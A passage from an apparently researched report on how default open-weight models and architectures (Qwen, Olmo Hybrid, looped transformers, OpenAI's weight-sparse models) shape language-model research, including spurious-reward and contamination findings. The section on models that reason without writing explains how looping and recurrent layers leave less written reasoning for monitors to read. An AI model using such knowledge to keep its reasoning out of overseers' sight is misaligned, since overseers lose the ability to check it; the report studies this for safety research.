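
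In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for the memorised answers inside the network. They copied internal activity from a Qwen model trained with spurious rewards into the original model, one layer at a time, and measured how much of the improvement each copy reproduced. Layers 18 to 20 seemed to trigger recall of stored answers. By strengthening or weakening particular neurons there, they could raise or lower the score on contaminated tests. They found nothing comparable in Llama using the same procedure. Scores on LiveMathBench did rise slightly. The same questions improved whether the rewards were correct, wrong or random, so some of the gain may have come from learning to set answers out properly.

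Part of the gain may also come from an artificially low starting score. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B did much worse with the official chat format than without it, and that much of its apparent improvement came from adapting to the format. Shao and colleagues' follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, reports that an irrelevant prompt raised the MATH-500 score by 19.4% with no training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked the untrained models' scores in seven papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*, and found them significantly too low, according to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar, 2026).

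### The replies

Chen and colleagues also argue that contamination can't fully explain the gains from random rewards, because these rewards also helped some models other than Qwen2.5-Math. These included QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, and a Llama model trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek's R1. The Llama model's MATH-500 score rose from 65.6% to 76.6% in 100 steps, although that run later broke down. The small Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which may also be contaminated, gained much less. They think random rewards help only strong models.

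This is good evidence that contamination isn't enough by itself, but weaker evidence that it is unnecessary. QwQ comes from the Qwen team. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that both models behind the modified Llama show contamination on MATH-500, but the ordinary Llama still got worse.

Their mathematical argument also explains less than it seems to. If n of G answers to a question are right, they calculate that random rewards cost the right answers, on average, a total of

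n × (G − n) ÷ G

With 16 answers, the loss is 4 if half are right but only 1.75 if 14 are, which helps explain why training is steadier for a strong model. But the loss equals the entire advantage (before dividing by the standard deviation) that the right answers would have had with correct rewards. Coin-flip rewards therefore leave them with no advantage on average, so something else has to explain why scores go up.

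Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found a more basic problem with the experiment on wrong answers. They checked 20 of the answers that Shao and colleagues had labelled as wrong and found that 8 were right. Some problems had several valid answers, and in other cases the checking software had failed to recognise a correct answer written in a different form. They removed 16.4% of the dataset after a fuller check. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the remaining data, it scored 9% below a model trained on clean data and about the same as a model rewarded for any boxed answer.

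This corrects the result for wrong answers but not the one for coin flips. Zhu and Kang tested random labels, which pushed the model below its starting score. But they labeled each problem with a random whole number from 1 to 1,000 and rewarded only answers that matched it. Rewards must therefore have been very rare, whereas a coin flip rewards half of all answers.

Researchers still disagree about why coin-flip rewards helped. Whatever the reason, a researcher who tested a worthless reward only on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and MATH-500 would have seen results that looked like a successful new method.

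### Is a second family enough?

The obvious remedy is to repeat the experiment on another model, as some researchers now do. *Self-Assessment Reinforcement Learning for Search-State Awareness in Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) tests a new way of training models that search for information. The main experiments use Qwen2.5-7B, with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct as a check. The Llama results strengthened the case for the new method. Between training steps 100 and 300, the standard method's average score fell from 52.3 to 44.4, while the new method's rose from 51.2 to 54.3.

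More often, it seems, findings from one model don't hold for a second. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) notes that findings about training with little or unreliable feedback often fail to transfer between Qwen and Llama. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026), a base Llama model trained on its own majority answers collapsed by step 40, while a base Qwen model lasted until about step 200. The comparison is not well controlled, because the Llama model had 8 billion parameters and the Qwen model had 1.5 billion.

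Repeating an experiment on a second model from the same company is a much weaker check than repeating it on another company's model. *WM-R1* (2026) describes a method for training AI agents to operate apps through their screens. The team tested it on Qwen2.5-VL, an image-and-text version of Qwen, then repeated the experiment on Qwen3-VL and described the method as "architecture-agnostic". But both are Alibaba models, and successive generations can share a quirk. Yan and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B, like Qwen2.5-Math-7B, completes truncated test questions from memory, while Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2 do not.

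Llama can show this weakness too. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found two kinds of reasoning task on which spurious rewards improved Llama. A field that had standardised on Llama and tested it mainly on those tasks could have made the same mistake.

Researchers can use a quirk once they know about it. Ettinger and colleagues trained the base version of Olmo 3 on random rewards to check for contamination. They reasoned that its scores would rise if it had memorised the tests, but the scores didn't rise. This is only modest evidence against contamination by itself, because random rewards also fail to raise scores on some models that probably are contaminated, but outsiders can also search Olmo 3's published training data.

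### Studying small models

The usual research models are also much smaller than the systems that companies build. Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured this gap across all of science in *The Rapid Growth of AI Foundation Model Usage in Science*. They linked 1,942 foundation models, which are large pre-trained models that people can adapt to many tasks, to 268,694 papers that cited them, then used a classifier to separate papers that used a model from those that only mentioned it. In 2024, the median model that developers built was 26 times larger than the median model that scientists adopted, up from 1.8 times larger five years earlier.

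The figure of 26 is weaker evidence about language models than it might seem, because part of the gap exists only because scientists and developers want different things. Image models accounted for nearly half of scientists' use in 2024, while language models, which are usually much larger, make up just over half of what developers build. A biologist counting cells in a photograph, for example, may need only a small network.

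Papers that used larger models tended to appear in more prominent journals. A tenfold increase in model size was associated with a journal impact factor 2.3 points higher, but the statistical model explained only about 5% of the variation. Rich laboratories can afford both larger models and better research, so this association doesn't show that larger models improved the science.

Size matters more when researchers are studying the language model itself. Researchers in language processing typically use models of about 8 billion parameters and hope that their findings apply to systems many times larger. Some findings do hold across a wide range of sizes. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning made Llama, OLMo and Qwen models better at recalling facts directly, including Qwen2.5 models of up to 72 billion parameters. Zhu and Kang found that errors in real training data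 for writing database queries reduced accuracy by 5% to 12% across five models, and their experiments included systems as large as DeepSeek-V3.1.

Other findings depend on model size. When trained with random rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B improved much more slowly than the 7-billion-parameter version, and by only 4.9 points on the AMC competition problems. A group with hardware for only the smaller model might have dismissed the effect as minor. Shao and colleagues suspect that larger models have more knowledge from pre-training for the rewards to bring out. Pythia's makers found a link between how often numbers appear in the training data and how accurately the model does arithmetic with them, but it was mostly absent in their smaller models.

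These examples are too few to support a rule, but they suggest that failing to find something in a small model is weak evidence that it is absent from a large one. This especially affects safety research, where the worrying behaviour may depend on abilities that small models lack. Finding the same effect at several sizes is better evidence that it also occurs in larger models, though even a model with 72 billion parameters is less than a tenth of the size of Muse Spark Open.

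### Methods that fit transformers

Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and OLMo 2 are all transformers. If a researcher gets the same result on all three, it probably isn't a quirk of one company's data, but it could still be a quirk of the transformer. This matters most for interpretability, the study of how models work inside, because its methods act directly on the parts of the network.

Some of these methods should carry over to other architectures fairly easily. Yan and colleagues used the logit lens, which converts the numbers at an intermediate layer into the word the model would produce if it stopped there. The method needs only a series of layers that pass information along in a shared format, and hybrid models normally have that too.

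Methods that depend on attention are harder to apply to models with recurrent layers. In a transformer, a researcher can look at a single attention head, one of several units that work in parallel in each layer, and see how much it draws on each earlier word. A recurrent layer merges earlier words into a memory of fixed size, so it has no such measure for each word. Yan and colleagues compared the effects of copying attention heads and copying MLPs, the parts of a transformer that process each word separately, from one model to another. Only one layer in five of Olmicro has attention, so a researcher could repeat the attention half of that experiment only in those layers and would need a new way to intervene in the rest.

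Software can hide this difference. Michaelov and colleagues point out that the most common library for running open models lets researchers use the same code to examine the internal states of many architectures. But code that runs without errors may still miss the important part of a new design. If a hybrid stores a fact in its recurrent memory, a researcher who examines only its attention heads could wrongly conclude that the fact isn't there.

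A better test is whether researchers can use the method to predict the effect of a change to the network. Yan and colleagues did this for Qwen when they altered the neurons they had identified and the score moved as expected. A method that works on a new architecture may still not find the same mechanism there. The mechanism appeared in only one of Qwen and Llama, even though they share an architecture.

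Anyone promoting a more alignable design runs the risk that researchers will judge it with methods made for other models. A hybrid could look harder to understand than a transformer only because people have spent years developing methods for transformers. It could also look safer than it is if those methods miss the parts of the model where problems would appear.

### The case for a shared model

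Studying the same model also has large benefits. *WM-R1* uses Qwen2.5-VL because most of the methods it is compared with already used it. When methods share a starting model, a difference in their results is more likely to come from the training method than from the starting model.

Sharing a model also makes mistakes easier to catch. Wu and colleagues could publish their evidence of contamination just a month after *Spurious Rewards* came out because they had the same Qwen weights and could repeat the experiment. Yan and colleagues examined a model that Shao and colleagues had trained, and Zhu and Kang checked the dataset that Shao's team had used. Nobody outside the company could have traced the recall of answers to particular layers in a closed model.

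Open weights don't guarantee that a result can be repeated, though. Michaelov and colleagues note that the same weights can give different results on different hardware or software, or at different numerical precision, so researchers should report these details and keep a copy of the model. They also recommend using models with published training data where possible. Qwen's training data wasn't published, so outsiders had to infer the contamination from the model's behaviour.

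Defaulting to a small model does little harm in some research. Stoltz and colleagues advise social scientists to start with small, open models, mainly so that others can repeat the work, and to test the whole procedure on examples from their own task. A sociologist who uses a model to sort interview transcripts can compare its labels with a person's. If they match well enough, it hardly matters whether a larger model would behave differently. But someone who studies reinforcement learning on Qwen to learn about language models in general can check their conclusions only by testing other models.

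Whoever chooses a field's default model therefore also chooses many of its blind spots, even with good intentions. Suppose a safety group made a hybrid the standard research model. A monitoring method might work on it because of a quirk of its training data, and researchers might credit the architecture instead. The group could reduce this risk by publishing the data and releasing an ordinary transformer trained on the same text, so that others could tell the two causes apart.

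## Can a release move the field to a different architecture?

Researchers who moved from Llama to Qwen were still studying transformers. Alibaba then changed Qwen's architecture with Qwen3.5, released in February 2026. It is a hybrid model, in which recurrent layers with a fixed-size memory replace most of the attention layers. Hybrids are the best available test of whether open releases can change the architecture researchers study, because several large developers have adopted them and some have not.

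### Why attention gets expensive

An attention layer compares each token with every earlier one. A text of n tokens needs about n² ÷ 2 comparisons, so doubling its length quadruples the number of comparisons. The software also stores numbers for every earlier token to avoid repeating calculations, so memory use grows with the text. In *Recent Developments in LLM Architectures*, Raschka identifies these compute and memory requirements as the main constraint on models that write out long reasoning or work as agents, since both keep a lot of text in use.

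A recurrent layer reads tokens in order and updates a fixed-size memory with each one, so the thousandth token takes no more computation than the tenth. Older recurrent networks were slow to train because each step needed the result of the previous one. Newer "linear" recurrent layers update their memory simply enough that the hardware can process many tokens at once during training.

Several of the main hybrids use a linear recurrent layer called Gated DeltaNet. Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*, define their version of it as follows:

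new memory = α × old memory × (I − 2β k kᵀ) + v kᵀ

output = new memory × q

The memory is a table of numbers, and I is the identity matrix, which leaves the table unchanged. For each token, the layer calculates a key k, which works like an address, a value v to store there, and a query q, which determines what to look up. The number α, between 0 and 1, makes everything in the memory fade a little. The number β, also between 0 and 1, controls what happens to the old content at address k. At β = 0.5, the layer erases it, so looking up k immediately afterwards returns exactly v. Near β = 1, the layer reverses the old content's sign, which helps it to follow things that alternate, such as a switch that somebody keeps flipping. (Qwen3.5 and Kimi Linear use β in place of 2β, so their layers can erase but not reverse.)

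The drawback is that the table fills up. Each key in the model Merrill and colleagues built has 96 numbers, so one table can hold at most 96 values without interference between them. The researchers compared how much memory different layers would need for a text of about 32,000 tokens.

| Type of layer | Memory per layer |
|---|---|
| Full attention | 512 MiB |
| Grouped-query attention, which shares stored numbers between heads | 128 MiB |
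| Grouped-query attention limited to the last 4,096 tokens | 16 MiB |
| Gated DeltaNet | 1.05 MiB |

A hybrid model keeps a few attention layers because they can retrieve an exact word from far back in the text, which a compressed memory often can't do.

### From Mamba to Qwen3.5

In December 2023, two releases, Mamba and Striped Hyena, persuaded many people that language models might not need attention in every layer. According to Lambert's *Olmo Hybrid and future LLM architectures* on Interconnects, this first wave faded. The designs were tricky to implement, open-source tools supported them poorly, and the models did worse than hoped as they got bigger. Researchers could download these models but mostly stayed with transformers, so releasing a new architecture is not enough to make it the default.

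Larger developers tried again in 2025.

| Model | Developer | Release | Recurrent layers for each attention layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next | Alibaba | 2025 | 3 (Gated DeltaNet) |
| Granite 4.0 | IBM | October 2025 | 9 (Mamba-2) |
| Kimi Linear | Moonshot AI | October 2025 | 3 (a variant of Gated DeltaNet) |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | Nvidia | Late 2025 | About 4 (Mamba-2) |
| Qwen3.5 | Alibaba | February 2026 | 3 (Gated DeltaNet) |

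IBM changed the architecture to reduce memory use. Trilogy AI's *The Resurgence of US Open LLMs* reports that Granite 4.0's design cut memory requirements for long texts by more than 70%.

The early results were mixed. Raschka's *Beyond Standard LLMs* describes how the Chinese company MiniMax returned to regular attention after using linear attention in an earlier model. Linear attention had seemed fine on ordinary prompts, but its accuracy was poor in reasoning and multi-turn conversations. In *Qwen3.5*, Marie (2026) judged that Qwen3-Next, with 80 billion parameters, did worse than the much smaller Qwen3 32B. Alibaba had trained Qwen3-Next on 15 trillion tokens, compared with 36 trillion for Qwen3 32B, so nobody could tell whether the architecture or the shorter training caused the difference.

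Marie regards Qwen3.5 as the answer because, at 397 billion parameters, it performed about as well as the best open models. This is good evidence that Gated DeltaNet works at that size. It doesn't show that the hybrid is better than a transformer, because Alibaba didn't release a transformer trained on the same data. In its announcement, quoted in *Qwen3.5* (Willison, 2026), Alibaba credits the design with "remarkable inference efficiency", meaning that the model is fast and cheap to run.

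Qwen3.5 mattered more for research than the earlier hybrids because researchers already used Qwen as their default open-weight model. Alibaba kept the hybrid design in Qwen3.6 and Qwen3.8, including versions with 27 billion parameters. A researcher who wants the latest Qwen now studies a hybrid without having to choose an architecture.

Not all other developers have followed. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* publishes fact sheets on new open models. Of the 48 models dated from July to late November 2026, 16 mix attention with recurrent layers, including Moonshot's Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, and models from Nvidia and the Korean company Upstage. Several of the 16 are other groups' adaptations of Qwen or Kimi models, so fewer than 16 developers chose the design themselves. Meta, Mistral, Tencent and DeepSeek used attention in every layer of their models listed for those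 months, though most of them limited how much earlier text each layer can use. IBM's Granite 4.1, with 30 billion parameters, also uses attention in every layer.

### The matched comparison in Olmo Hybrid

Most hybrid models differ from their competitors in data, size and training as well as architecture. Merrill and colleagues, mainly at Ai2, wanted a comparison with fewer of these differences. They took the design of Olmo 3 7B, a transformer in which three of every four layers attend only to a limited number of preceding tokens, and replaced those layers with Gated DeltaNet layers. They made the new layers slightly narrower so that the two models would have similar parameter counts (7.0 billion against 6.8 billion) and train at similar speeds. They trained Olmo Hybrid on 6 trillion tokens and released it in March 2026 with its code and training logs.

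Olmo Hybrid matched Olmo 3's score on the MMLU exam with 49% fewer training tokens, and its accuracy at predicting ordinary web text with 35% fewer. Because the two models trained at similar speeds, the savings in computing power were about as large.

The 35% is probably the better guide to the general benefit, since MMLU is only one test. Some of the difference may also come from the data. Ai2's *Introducing Olmo Hybrid* (2026) mentions that the hybrid was trained on an improved mixture of text that the institute had prepared for the larger Olmo 3. Merrill and colleagues therefore trained much smaller models, from 60 million to 1 billion parameters, on identical data. The hybrid beat the transformer at every size. At 1 billion parameters, its average prediction error on a set of test questions was 0.669 bits per byte, against 0.682 for the transformer. The gap is small, and models of the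 same nominal size had somewhat different parameter counts, but the hybrid's lead at every size is unlikely to be due to chance.

Ai2 predicts from these smaller runs that a transformer would need about 1.3 times as many tokens as a hybrid at 1 billion parameters, and 1.9 times as many at 70 billion. The prediction for 70 billion is a long extrapolation, and the fitted curves were too uncertain to establish that they differ.

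Among the finished base models, the hybrid's clearest advantage was with long texts. On RULER, a test of finding and using information in a long input, it scored 85.0 at 64,000 tokens, compared with 70.9 for Olmo 3. The hybrid scored 76.9 when it was extended to long inputs with Olmo 3's method, so about 8 points of the gap came from using a different method. At 4,000 tokens, Olmo 3 was slightly ahead.

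Merrill and colleagues attribute the hybrid's efficiency to what each kind of layer can compute. Transformers have trouble tracking something that changes step by step, such as a chessboard during a game. Recurrent layers can do this but have trouble with exact recall. A hybrid can do both, and the team proved that it can also solve some problems that neither kind of layer can solve alone. They argue that a network able to represent more of the subtasks in language should need less data to learn them. But one of their results doesn't fit this explanation well. The version of Gated DeltaNet that can't reverse its memory should be less powerful in theory, yet it improved with scale at almost the same rate, so the hybrid's measured advantage is better established than the reason for it.

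The matched pair also lets researchers investigate what an architecture is good at. Ai2's *Which tokens does a hybrid model predict better?* (2026) compared the two models' predictions one token at a time. The hybrid's advantage was about twice as large on nouns, verbs and adjectives as on words such as "the" and "of". It almost disappeared when the next token repeated a phrase from earlier in the passage, where attention can look up the answer. Researchers could not have learned this by comparing Qwen3.5 with Llama, because those models differ in too many other ways.

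### How software held hybrids back

Lambert, who led the post-training of Olmo Hybrid, described the open-source software for new architectures as "horrific". A hybrid should need especially little compute for reinforcement learning, in which a model writes enormous numbers of long answers. But vLLM, a common program for running open models, used much less developed code for the recurrent layers than for attention.

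This code was slower and caused numerical errors. A recurrent layer updates the same memory thousands of times, so small rounding errors can build up. Olmo Hybrid's test scores fell sharply with two of vLLM's features for speeding up models turned on, so the team had to switch them off, which made the model run much more slowly.

Merrill and colleagues estimated how much compute a full reinforcement-learning run would need to generate answers. The last two columns compare the original March paper with the April revision.

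| Text length in tokens | Olmo 3 7B | Hybrid at full speed (April) | Hybrid with reliable settings (March) | Hybrid with reliable settings (April) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 9.1 | 2.2 | 4.3 | 3.7 |
| 16,000 | 18.2 | 10.5 | 16.0 | 13.1 |
| 32,000 | 73.8 | 44.2 | 93.9 | 58.9 |

(In thousands of processor-hours.)

Lambert wrote in March that the hybrid took more computing to train with reinforcement learning than Olmo 3, an ordinary transformer. That was true then only for the longest texts, where the hybrid needed 27% more. By April, it needed 20% less than Olmo 3 with the same settings. With software that was both fast and reliable, the saving would have been 40%. Olmo 3 7B lacks grouped-query attention, which most modern transformers have, so a hybrid would have a smaller advantage over them.

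Lambert expected the tools to need another three to six months of work. The April figures suggest that programmers can fix much of the problem quickly once a widely used model depends on the tools. Alibaba was in an easier position from the start. SemiAnalysis lists Qwen3.5's weights as compatible with vLLM and three other common programs. Compatibility doesn't guarantee speed or correct numbers, as Olmo Hybrid showed, but programmers have a strong reason to fix problems with a model that thousands of people want to run.

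Weak software can also mislead researchers about which design is better. In the March version of their paper, Merrill and colleagues reported that a model built only from Mamba-2 layers performed very poorly, with an error of 2.39 bits per byte at 1 billion parameters. They had used what they called the default implementation. In April, they corrected the figure to 0.718, only slightly worse than the transformer's 0.682. A hybrid with Mamba-2 layers had trailed the transformer at every size in the March results, but beat it at most sizes in the corrected ones. A group choosing an architecture in March could have rejected Mamba-2 because of the incorrect figures.

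Training data didn't carry over perfectly either. Lambert's team reused the Olmo 3 recipe, which trains a model partly on answers written by stronger models. After the last stage they tried, the hybrid scored 73.6 on MMLU, against 69.1 for Olmo 3, but only 10.2 on the AIME 2025 mathematics problems, against 20.4. Lambert's best guess is that a different architecture needs different teacher models. In Arthur's model of increasing returns, training recipes are then one more thing that a new architecture can only partly reuse.

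### Have researchers followed?

Some releases have moved research toward a different architecture. *Integral DeltaNet*, *Dual DeltaNet* and *SWGDN*, all from October or November 2026, propose changes to the DeltaNet family of layers. *SpectralShift* (2026) extends Gated DeltaNet to longer texts and says that technical reports on released hybrid models barely discuss this problem.

Other researchers have begun to study how hybrids work internally. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) finds that the recurrent layers help determine what information to retrieve, and the attention layers then retrieve it. This held for both Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2. Someone who examined only the attention layers, as methods made for transformers encourage, would see the retrieval but miss much of how its target was determined.

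These papers show that research on hybrids exists, but not how common it is. The counts by Dunivin and by Dong and colleagues group models by family or company, so their Qwen figures combine transformers and hybrids. The counts also end in June 2026, four months after Qwen3.5, and researchers were still publishing work on Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 that year. The open-weight models that researchers use by default have probably begun to shift towards hybrids, but nobody has measured how far.

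It is also hard to say which release deserves the credit. Researchers at MIT and Nvidia had published Gated DeltaNet before Alibaba used it, and the free library Flash Linear Attention, available since January 2024, contained fast code for such layers. Merrill and colleagues used that library for their experiments. Developers needed the idea and the code but not anyone's trained weights, which mattered more to later researchers who wanted a capable hybrid to study. A release that helps developers adopt a new architecture may therefore do little for researchers who want to study it, and vice versa.

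### How parts of DeepSeek's design spread

In December 2024, DeepSeek released V3, a large transformer with multi-head latent attention, which compresses the numbers that attention has to store. According to ByteByteGo's *The Architecture Behind Open-Source LLMs*, Moonshot openly used V3's architecture as the starting point for Kimi K2 and enlarged it to a trillion parameters. In February 2026, Zhipu AI (Z.ai) built DeepSeek's later sparse attention into GLM-5. Sparse attention picks out the earlier tokens that seem most relevant, then applies full attention only to those.

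There is little evidence that laboratories copied V3's architecture because software for running it already existed, though people sometimes give this explanation. Keeping the architecture does let a laboratory use that software from the first day. BestHub's *Inside GLM-5* connects GLM-5's reuse of the architecture with compatibility, but this shows a benefit of the choice, not Zhipu's reason for making it. DeepSeek had also reported training V3 for only $5.576 million, which gave other laboratories good reason to copy the design even if they had to write their own software.

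Since then, developers have mostly borrowed individual parts. Raschka's *GLM-5.3-Flash Architecture Notes* describes a model from August 2026 that combines Kimi's recurrent layers with DeepSeek's sparse attention and DeepSeek's way of passing information between layers. Mistral and Tencent have also used versions of the sparse attention. Moonshot added sparse attention to a model it had already trained, replacing 24 attention layers in Kimi K3 to make Kimi K3.1 Pro.

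The hybrids spread in a similar way. Gated DeltaNet can replace an attention layer while the rest of the transformer stays the same, including the parts that process each word separately. A developer can therefore try it and keep most existing code. It would be much harder to persuade developers to adopt an architecture that changed every part of the network at once.

### Models that reason without writing

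Some new designs may make models harder to oversee. One is the looped transformer, which passes text through some of its layers several times before producing the next token. Raschka traces the idea to the Universal Transformer of 2018. In 2025, Geiping and colleagues explored a version that could repeat a block of layers more times for problems that needed more computation. Larger developers have since taken up looping.

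| Model | Separate layers | Layers each token passes through |
|---|---|---|
| Ouro-Thinking 2.6B (ByteDance, 2025) | 48 | 192 |
| Nanbeige 4.2 (July 2026) | 22 | 44 |
| Dory1.0 4B (Nvidia, October 2026) | 36 | 56 |
| Inkling 2 Mini (Thinking Machines Lab, November 2026) | 24 | 48 |
| GLM-5.4 (Z.ai, November 2026) | 78 | 106 |

Looping a model's layers is attractive because it adds computation without adding weights to store. Willison (2026), in *GLM-5.4*, quotes Thinking Machines Lab's explanation that looping lets its model "apply more reasoning and reach the right answer with fewer tokens". Z.ai also claims that GLM-5.4, with 750 billion parameters, is as capable as models three or four times larger. Maier (2026), in *GLM-5.4 Runs Its Middle Layers Twice*, points out that the company published no benchmark scores for the model to support this. Z.ai had not released the weights by then,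 so outsiders couldn't examine how the loop works.

Users pay per token, so using fewer saves them money, but it also leaves less text for a monitor to read. Korbak and colleagues' argument for monitoring written reasoning depends on a transformer being able to do only so much before it has to write something down, and looping raises that limit. For GLM-5.4 the increase is modest, from 78 layers to 106, and an ordinary transformer with 106 layers would raise the same concern. The concern would be more serious if a model could loop indefinitely. Dory's default is two passes, but users can already change that number.

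Hybrids weaken the same safeguard in a less obvious way. A recurrent layer updates its memory with every token, so it can carry out some long step-by-step calculations that a transformer would have to write down. Merrill and colleagues regard this ability as the hybrid's main advantage. The safeguard is only partly lost, because information still can't get from a late layer back to an early one except through the text. Merrill and colleagues acknowledge that they did not consider how the change of architecture affects safety. It would be valuable to test whether a hybrid's written reasoning reveals less than a matched transformer's, and Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid are well suited to such tests.

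It is also unclear whether the leading closed models use a recurrent design. Lambert put the chance that one of the three frontier models does at about 50%, but called this a total guess.

### Has any architecture spread because it was easier to understand?

None of the architectures in this section spread only because it was released openly. IBM and Alibaba adopted hybrids to save memory and computing, Ai2 found that hybrids learn more from the same data, and other laboratories copied DeepSeek's attention because it made long texts cheaper to process. Looped models do more computation with the same number of weights. Open releases let these ideas spread quickly between companies and then to academics, but each idea already offered developers something they wanted. Researchers studied how hybrids work internally only after developers had adopted them.

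The closest counterexample is Pythia, which has separate embedding and unembedding matrices, a choice EleutherAI made partly to help interpretability research. But this was a small change, and researchers had other reasons to use Pythia. Weight-sparse transformers make much larger changes to the architecture so that models are easier to interpret, but they train too inefficiently to be attractive for products.

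Developers sometimes accept a less efficient design. Raschka reports that Nanbeige 4.2 kept only about 75% of the token efficiency of a standard architecture, and that its developers chose the design anyway because looping made the model deeper without adding weights. Developers might accept a similar loss of efficiency for a design that is easier to align, but probably only if it also gave them a benefit they could sell.

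## What have safety-minded groups released, and who used it?

OpenAI and the start-up Guide Labs have released language models designed to be easier to understand. Google DeepMind and Anthropic have released tools for looking inside ordinary transformers. A new design could change what researchers study, but only if they give up models and software they know. The tools work on models researchers already have, so they make it more attractive to keep studying ordinary transformers.

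### OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers

Most neurons in an ordinary, or dense, transformer respond to several unrelated things, and each connects to thousands of others. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes the alternative that the company tried, a network with more neurons but only a few dozen connections for each. Gao and colleagues built these models on a design much like GPT-2's and trained them on Python code:

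1. They started with an ordinary network in which every weight could take any value.
2. After each training step, the software ranked the weights in each matrix by size and set all but the largest to zero.
3. Over the course of training, they lowered the share of weights that could stay above or below zero. In the sparsest models, this share ended at about 1 in 1,000.

For example, if six weights were 0.9, −0.7, 0.3, 0.1, −0.05 and 0.02 after a training step and the limit was two, the software would keep 0.9 and −0.7 and set the other four to zero. A zeroed weight can become nonzero again later, because the software still calculates how every weight should change.

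To measure whether this made the models easier to understand, the team wrote 20 simple tasks in which a model chooses between two ways to continue a piece of Python. For each task, they froze as many of the model's internal parts as they could at their average values while keeping the average error at 0.15, equivalent to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. They call the remaining parts a circuit. The 16-fold difference in size between dense and sparse models' circuits comes from this test.

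One circuit closes quotation marks. Python accepts text in single or double quotes, but the closing mark has to match the opening one. The model does this in four steps:

1. In the first layer, one neuron becomes active at any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. Ten layers later, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and ignores the text in between.
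3. The same head copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text.
4. A positive value makes the model predict a double mark, and a negative value makes it predict a single one.

The circuit has 12 parts and nine connections. It still works when the researchers disable the rest of the model, and disabling only the circuit makes the model fail at the task.

The circuit for closing lists is better evidence that the team understood the model, because they used it to predict a mistake. To decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two, the model detects opening brackets and averages that signal over all the text so far. Two opening brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but in 100 tokens they give only 0.02. Gao and colleagues therefore expected the model to use the wrong number of closing brackets in long lists, and it did. Dense models of similar ability made the same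 mistake, so the team had learned something about ordinary models from the sparse one. This circuit was much harder to isolate, though. Its main components have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the team doubted that anyone could trace it without already knowing the task.

Zeroing more weights in a network of a given size makes its circuits simpler but also makes its predictions worse. A bigger network with the same number of nonzero weights improves both, but the team could not keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. A sparse model also needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train and run as a dense model of similar ability. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, still lists both problems.

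Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone will train frontier models this way. They hope instead to build a fully interpretable model of moderate size, perhaps as capable as GPT-3. In a short post, *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao described having to train a special model as a downside the team accepted to get clean circuits. The release therefore shouldn't be judged as an attempt to replace the ordinary transformer.

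The team also tried to use sparse models to explain dense ones. They trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate between the two models' internal activity at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's record of which quotation mark had opened the text and used a bridge to apply that change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other mark. The team suggests doing the same for a narrow but important behaviour such as deception, but so far they have shown it only for very simple tasks.

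### What outsiders did with the sparse models

OpenAI released the weights and circuits of all the sparse models in its experiments, along with code for displaying them. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing the internal features of many models, also has a viewer for the work by Gao and colleagues. OpenAI put a ready-to-run model on Hugging Face, *Sparse Model from Gao et al. 2025*, which has 0.4 billion parameters and a permissive Apache 2.0 licence. It was downloaded 1,309 times in a month in early 2026, very few for an OpenAI model.

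OpenAI's code did not include the algorithm that finds the circuits. For *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) wrote a version of it during a fellowship at Anthropic and trained new sparse models on short stories. The main result mostly held up. Sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model on two of three language tasks, but on the third only two of the sparse models did.

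Drori also found that the algorithm can produce circuits that don't reflect how the model works. In one test, the circuit had to do a nonsensical task, following a male name with "is" and a female name with "when". The algorithm still found a circuit that was right more than 95% of the time, using about 30 parts, compared with about 10 for the sensible version of the task. In another test, Drori kept one type of sentence out of the search. The full model chose the right pronoun in 81% of these sentences, but many of the circuits got almost all of them wrong.

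Drori set unused parts to zero, while OpenAI had set them to their average values, which Drori thinks might have given more faithful circuits. Drori also blames the search algorithm rather than sparse training. But the 16-fold figure depends on a similar algorithm, so it is weaker evidence than it appears.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) avoided this problem in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* by studying one weight at a time. They set a weight to zero, recorded where in a collection of text the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write short programs that describe those places. One weight in Drori's model, for instance, matters near words such as "called" and "shouted". They then tested the best description on new text. To pass, it had to meet two conditions: restoring the weight only where the description applied undid at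 least 75% of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else undid no more than 25%.

| Model | Nonzero weights that passed on one new set of text | Nonzero weights that passed reliably across ten sets |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia, 70 million parameters (dense) | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Drori's two models give the best comparison because they share an architecture and training text. OpenAI's model was trained on Python code, which may be easier to describe with short rules than the mixed text Pythia was trained on. An abstract for the ICML 2026 machine-learning conference, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gives ranges of 17–35% for sparse models and 5–9% for dense ones, which match the easier test. On the harder test, the sparse models have a larger relative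 advantage, but about 85% of the nonzero weights in OpenAI's model have no reliable description.

Other researchers took the idea of sparse weights back to ordinary models. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, approximate a dense weight matrix W as the product of two matrices made mostly of zeros:

W ≈ A × B

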